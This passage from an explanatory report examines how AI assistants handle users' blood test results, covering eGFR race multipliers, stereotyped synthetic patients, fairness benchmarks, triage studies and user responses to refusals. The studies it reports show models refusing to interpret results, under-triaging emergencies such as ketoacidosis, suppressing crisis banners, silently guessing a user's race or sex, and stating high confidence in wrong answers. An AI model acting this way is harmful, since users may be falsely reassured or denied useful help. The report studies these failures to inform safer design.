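| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55 |
| 2021 equation | none | 55 |

GPT-4's race multiplier for estimated kidney function was almost the same as the one in the 2009 equation, and Claude's was closer to the 1.21 of the 1999 equation. Either would raise this patient's estimate above the decision limit of 60, although medical societies had already dropped the race adjustment. Gemini's multiplier was close to 1, so the error was avoidable even then.

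GPT-4's overestimation of eGFR was a larger problem than race. Its estimates averaged 112, compared with 93 from the 2021 equation for the same patients. Calculating eGFR from the 2021 equation with ordinary software, instead of having the model estimate it, would remove both errors.

Newer models do not necessarily produce less stereotyped output. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, to invent American patients with 18 common conditions. They collected 36,000 cases and compared the patients' race and sex with published figures. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4.

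In a small sample of DeepSeek's reasoning, the model often described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a patient from that group, without accounting for actual rates. If 40% of people with a disease are Black, the most typical patient may be Black, but a model that always picks the typical patient will then pick only Black patients.

The study had models invent patients and did not test the advice they give about a real person's result. It does suggest a danger in guessing who the user is from the topic. A model that assumes a patient is Black whenever someone mentions lupus could apply a race adjustment to a user who never mentioned race. Both models are also now old, and Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study instead of testing GPT-4 again.

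### Differences that models ignore

For haemoglobin, a developer would be wrong to try to prevent such errors by telling the model to treat everyone the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mistake outside medicine in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that most fairness tests reward models for ignoring group differences, including real ones. Of the 37 earlier language model tests they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

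Their own test has 16,000 questions in eight sets. The answer to half of the questions depends on the group. One factual set is about American law, which lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for some jobs but forbids most employers to consider religion. Other sets are about value judgments, such as whether one insult does more harm than another.

The researchers used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group. To calculate contextual awareness, they added those correct answers to the second-half answers in which the model wrongly separated the groups, then found what share of the total was correct.

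The same scores would work for reference ranges. Suppose 100 tests need separate ranges for men and women and another 100 do not. A model that gives separate ranges for all 200 scores 1.0 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness (100 ÷ 200). A model that correctly separates the sexes for 60 of the first 100 tests and wrongly separates them for 10 of the others scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.86 for contextual awareness (60 ÷ 70). The first model would label differences as normal whether or not they were harmful, and the second would miss anaemic men.

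Two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, had nearly perfect results on the usual fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers gave three of the larger models standard instructions to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. One of the instructions said the law forbade considering any protected characteristic. Under these instructions, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

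The fall was smaller for factual questions than for questions about values, and reference ranges are factual. Wang and colleagues also say their test does not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently. It is therefore plausible but untested that an instruction against bias would make an assistant give everybody the same haemoglobin range.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models can often recognise such differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether group membership should matter and only then answer. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But they used only the questions about values, because a wrong answer to a factual question may only mean that the model lacks the fact. Giving a model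 the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final decision.

For blood tests, the developer rather than the model can decide which facts about a patient matter. A table could list them for each test: sex or hormone treatment for haemoglobin, age for D-dimer, and age and sex but not race for eGFR. This would guard against both missing relevant differences, which a general instruction to ignore differences would make worse, and applying irrelevant ones, which a general instruction to consider them would make worse.

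### Asking again or using what the product knows

The main objection to silent inference is that users can't correct a guess they never see. A man who reads "125 is normal" can't tell that the assistant took him for a woman. If it asks his sex and he mistypes the answer, he has a chance to notice. ChatGPT users can view and delete their saved memories, but few are likely to check them before asking about a blood test.

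The usual reply is that many people have already told the assistant their age and sex and don't want to repeat them. Zaman and Hoque describe how OpenAI promotes its memory feature partly as a way to avoid this repetition. Repeated questions are tedious, and some people would give up before getting an answer.

That is a good argument for saving the facts, but not for using them silently. Suppose that an assistant remembers every user's sex correctly, that one question in ten is about somebody else, and that half of those people are of the other sex. The assistant would then have the patient's sex wrong 5% of the time. In the earlier comparison, calling a result of 125 normal was better than asking only if the assistant was more than 98% sure that the patient was a woman. On these assumptions, even a perfect memory would be good enough only if fewer than 4% of questions were about other people.

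The assistant can avoid most of the repetition by stating what it has assumed: "You told me before that you're a woman, and 125 is normal for a woman. If this is someone else's result, I'd need their age and sex, because it would be low for a man." A user whose details are right doesn't have to reply, and a daughter asking about her father can see the mistake.

Telling users what the assistant has assumed about them works less well when the assumption is a guess. Few people would want to read that the assistant thinks they are Black because of their name or grammar. A guess can still be a reason to ask. If a user has been talking about their new baby and then pastes in a blood count, the assistant should ask whose it is before choosing a range.

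Repeating a saved fact can also reveal it to the wrong person. If a couple share an account, an answer that begins "since you're pregnant" could tell one partner about the pregnancy before the other is ready to share it. For something that private, the assistant can give the pregnancy range alongside the usual one and let the reader choose which applies.

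## What people do when an AI calls a result normal or declines to say

An assistant can apply the right range to the right patient and still do harm, depending on what the reader does next. The case for refusing depends on people believing a wrong "normal", and on those who get no answer checking their report or calling a doctor. The case for a conditional answer depends on people reading the conditions and acting on them. Researchers have tested whether people believe a wrong "normal" much more thoroughly than they have tested the other assumptions.

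### A patient who felt reassured

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, including laboratory results, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's figure a month earlier was 230 million. Neither figure shows how many of them paste in a blood result.

WBHM's *Lab results confusing?* describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee whose doctor told her that her routine blood tests were fine overall. Her lab report listed a raised carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap, a figure calculated from the salts in the blood. She wrote back to ask about them and put the results into Claude while she waited. Claude reported nothing alarming, so she wasn't anxious. She still followed up with her doctor, who after four weeks ordered a repeat and an extra test that Miller had suggested. Both were normal.

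The reassurance Miller received did no harm, but a doctor had already seen her results, and she kept asking questions anyway. People who feel reassured and never contact a doctor are much less likely to appear in a news story.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

In a 2024 poll that WBHM cites, 56% of people who use AI were not confident that chatbots give accurate information. People seem less sceptical when they read a particular answer. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers.

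The researchers showed some of the answers to 300 people in three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, participants who didn't know who had written the answers rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, including advice to seek care they did not need.

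Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong, because an answer could get that label if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" accurate. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and an intention to follow advice is weaker evidence than an action. The model is now several generations old, but newer models write at least as fluently, so their errors are unlikely to be easier to spot.

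Bean and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which people used the chatbots themselves. The team, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, calls the experiment the largest study yet of chatbots giving medical advice to the public.

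When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Part of the problem was that participants left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion when a model gave them several. Small differences in wording also affected the models' advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

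All three models have since been replaced, and newer ones ask more questions. But someone who types "haemoglobin 125, is that normal?" has also left out any symptoms, and a model can't take black stools into account if nobody has mentioned them.

### Tests of emergency advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health could tell how urgently a patient needed care. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses.

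The version with results resembled a question a real user might ask. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the imaginary patient gave their results with reference ranges, said they had just appeared on the hospital's website, and asked how urgently to act. The assistant had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The supplement lists the underlying model as GPT-5 mini with thinking.

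ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But all 64 responses were about just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the assistant got all 128 responses right.

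The ketoacidosis case is the most relevant to blood results. Given symptoms alone, the assistant sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 attempts. When laboratory results were added, it failed to do so in 5 of 16, even though the results showed high glucose and acidic blood. In some of those five answers, it described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Even if its reference ranges were all correct, it gave the normal results too much weight. However, this is only one scenario, and across both emergencies the effect of adding results could be due to chance.

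In a different scenario, a man reported thinking about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Ramaswamy and colleagues rightly call this a serious safety failure, but normal results did not consistently suppress the banner. In another scenario, it appeared 16 times with results and seven times without. Across all seven suicide scenarios, it appeared in 18 of 112 responses with results and 23 of 112 without.

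Normal results also helped in some cases. For a patient with a mild sore throat, they reduced unnecessary advice to see a doctor from 13 of 16 responses to none. The assistant gave the right advice on mildly raised liver enzymes in 31 of 32 responses, but in seven of 32 responses about a low platelet count found on a routine test, it told the patient to monitor it at home, although the doctors wanted a visit within weeks.

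### When the answer is more than one letter

The test did not allow clarifying questions and required a one-letter answer, so the assistant could not give a conditional answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran one version of each of the 60 cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

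| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The scoring explains much of why free text looks so much more dangerous in this table. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models being tested, also converted every free-text answer into a letter, based on its main recommendation and ignoring any advice about what to do if things changed. In the patient's wording, every "miss" advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check.

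About 60% of all the free-text answers were conditional in this way, so current models already tend towards the third policy when they can write freely. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers scored as misses considered them safe. But they are safe only if the patient does the check and then goes, and neither study involved patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask its questions and receive scripted replies.

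Users can't rely on an assistant's stated confidence to spot dangerous answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

By June 2026, OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, which it describes as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The product has therefore changed since the 52% figure was measured, and that figure was never a good estimate of how often the product missed emergencies in general.

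### Why a damaged liver can have normal enzymes

Better models and ranges can't prevent false reassurance when the test itself misses the disease. Liver enzymes are the clearest example. They reflect current injury, while scar tissue builds up over years and remains after the injury slows. A badly scarred liver may also have fewer cells left to leak enzymes.

In 2015, Harman and colleagues published a study of patients at two English general practices who had risk factors for liver disease, such as type 2 diabetes or heavy drinking. They used a scan to measure liver stiffness, which increases with scarring. Of the 98 patients with raised stiffness, 71 (72%) had normal liver enzymes. Not all of these patients had advanced scarring, but in an earlier American biopsy study by Mofrad and colleagues, 18 of 51 people with fatty liver and normal levels of the liver enzyme ALT did, including six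 with cirrhosis. Doctors had reasons to do those biopsies, so advanced scarring would be much less common among everyone with fatty liver and a normal ALT.

A normal result can leave a person's risk almost unchanged. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with type 2 diabetes have advanced liver scarring, and that ALT is normal in 70 of those 100 and in 765 of the other 900. Of the 835 people with normal results, 70 (8.4%) have advanced scarring, compared with 10% of the whole group.

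When an assistant tells one of these people "your ALT is normal", it is stating a fact about the enzyme, but many readers will take it to mean "your liver is fine". The assistant should add that a normal ALT doesn't rule out scarring, even if the ALT range is perfectly personalised.

### What follows a mildly abnormal result

False alarms are easier to count, because the appointments they lead to are recorded. In 2019, Watson and colleagues used the records of 160,000 British patients to study blood tests for inflammation, which GPs order for many vague symptoms. They estimated that every 1,000 tests produce 236 false positives, which lead to 710 extra GP appointments, 229 appointments for more blood tests and 24 referrals within six months. That is about three GP appointments and one blood test appointment per false positive, although some of the visits may have been for the symptoms that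 prompted the test. A drawback of purely personal ranges is that they flag so many results, which leads to more of these appointments.

Seeing test results online worries fewer patients than doctors often fear. In 2023, Steitz and colleagues surveyed 8,139 patients at four American medical centres who had looked up their results online. About 96% wanted to see results immediately, even before a clinician had reviewed them. Among people with normal results, 5.0% said that seeing them before hearing from a clinician had made them more worried, compared with 16.5% of people with abnormal results. The survey covered only patients who had chosen to look, so it may have missed more anxious people.

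The way a result is displayed can prevent some of these false alarms. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2018) showed 1,618 American adults imaginary results for ALT, creatinine and platelets, and asked how urgent they seemed. Everyone saw the standard range, and some saw the result on a scale with an extra line further out, labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The line made slightly abnormal ALT and creatinine results seem less urgent, and fewer people wanted to call a doctor urgently or go to hospital. It made no general difference for platelets. Seriously abnormal results seemed just as urgent with the line as without it.

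In an earlier experiment, the same group found that replacing a table of numbers with a simple scale also made slightly abnormal results seem less urgent. An assistant could do something similar in words by saying how far outside the range a result is and at roughly what level doctors start to act quickly.

The extra line could falsely reassure some people, such as a man whose creatinine has risen from 0.8 to 1.2 mg/dL, or someone with mildly raised ALT and a badly scarred liver. The participants also reacted to imaginary results, with no history or symptoms of their own. An assistant that uses the line should explain that it marks urgency, and that a result short of it may still need a routine appointment.

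Telling worried people that a result is normal may also reassure them less than one would expect. Rolfe and Burton (2013) combined 14 trials of tests for symptoms that were unlikely to have a serious cause, with 3,828 patients in total. Testing did little to reduce patients' worry or anxiety, although it may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor.

### What people do after a refusal

None of the experiments above gave people an assistant that refused to answer, so there is only indirect evidence on whether someone with a blood result would search elsewhere, rephrase the question, wait or call a doctor after a refusal.

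Wester and colleagues (2024) studied people's opinions of different kinds of refusal by language models. People found a brief refusal without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally preferred one that redirected them to something the model could help with. The study wasn't about laboratory results and did not record what people did next. Still, it suggests that people would prefer "What range does your report give?" to "I can't interpret test results."

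The control group in the Oxford trial roughly represents people who get no answer from a chatbot. They did at least as well as the chatbot users, which suggests that losing access to the 2024 models would have done people little harm on average. But someone who has just been refused an answer may behave differently from someone who was never offered a chatbot. A refused user can try another assistant within seconds, and ordinary search engines now show AI answers too. When Google withdrew its liver summaries, it still offered its AI Mode for the same searches.

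Miller turned to Claude because her doctor had not yet replied. The delay had the same effect as a refusal. If many people look for another source when they don't get an answer, a cautious assistant that refuses may send them to a less cautious one.

People who are told to see a doctor don't always go. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, includes a study by Judson and colleagues in which 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. That study took place during the COVID-19 surge, when people had unusual reasons to avoid hospitals, and some of the patients may not have needed emergency care. In another study in the review, a tool advised some people to seek more care than they needed, and only 60% of them intended to follow the advice. A vaguer instruction to "ask a clinician"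 might persuade even fewer.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign people with real, non-urgent results to an assistant that refuses, one that asks for the printed range, or one that gives a conditional answer. After a month, they could check who had contacted a doctor and who should have, according to a doctor who read the same reports.

### A patient with an appointment booked

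For someone seeing a doctor next week, most mistakes by the assistant do little harm. A refusal or a false alarm leaves them uncertain or worried for a few days. False reassurance does little damage as long as they keep the appointment, so the assistant should tell them to keep it whatever the result.

It can also help them prepare. Adam Rodman, a doctor in Massachusetts, told WBHM about a patient who uploaded his hospital results to ChatGPT to draw up questions for his visit. The exception is a result that can't wait a week, such as a haemoglobin of 60 g/L. Refusing to interpret that result would be dangerous because the person already has an appointment and may wait for it.

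### A patient without access to care

False reassurance and refusal both do the most harm to people who can't easily see a doctor, because nobody else is likely to catch the mistake. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that Americans who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital send ChatGPT over 580,000 health messages a week. It also reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours (8am to 5pm). That share is not much higher than an even spread over the day would produce, since 15 of the 24 hours fall outside those times.

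One of OpenAI's own examples shows how a specific answer can help. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision in Indonesia, which the family had put down to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high, and went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it isn't evidence of how often such advice is right. But a family that has to travel for hours needs to know which finding would justify the journey, and they can't learn that from a model that refuses to answer.

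The assistant could give this reader a conditional answer and the cheapest useful next step, such as asking a local clinic for a repeat test. False alarms cost this reader more than most, because a needless visit can mean losing a day's pay as well as paying the fare.

### A person who ordered the test privately

People who buy a blood test for themselves usually have a printed range but no doctor who ordered the test and is expecting the result. Most are well, so false alarms are the most common problem. Suppose 1,000 people buy a test for a disease that ten of them have. If the test flags eight of the ten and 5% of the healthy people, about 58 people are flagged, of whom only eight are ill. In the earlier liver example, where one person in six had the disease, four in five of those flagged were ill.

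A refusal would send all 58 people to doctors who did not order the test. If each false alarm led to three appointments, as in the British inflammation study, the 50 healthy people would use about 150 appointments. An assistant could reduce that number by explaining how often healthy people's results fall just outside a range and asking about symptoms, though it should not talk the other eight out of seeing a doctor.

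False reassurance is a risk for this reader too, especially if they bought the test to avoid talking to a doctor. Someone worried about their drinking might take a normal ALT as permission to keep drinking. The assistant should ask why they ordered the test. Someone who was only curious, feels well and has one result barely outside its range can usually raise it at their next routine appointment. But someone worried about their drinking should ask about a check for liver scarring, even if every result is normal.
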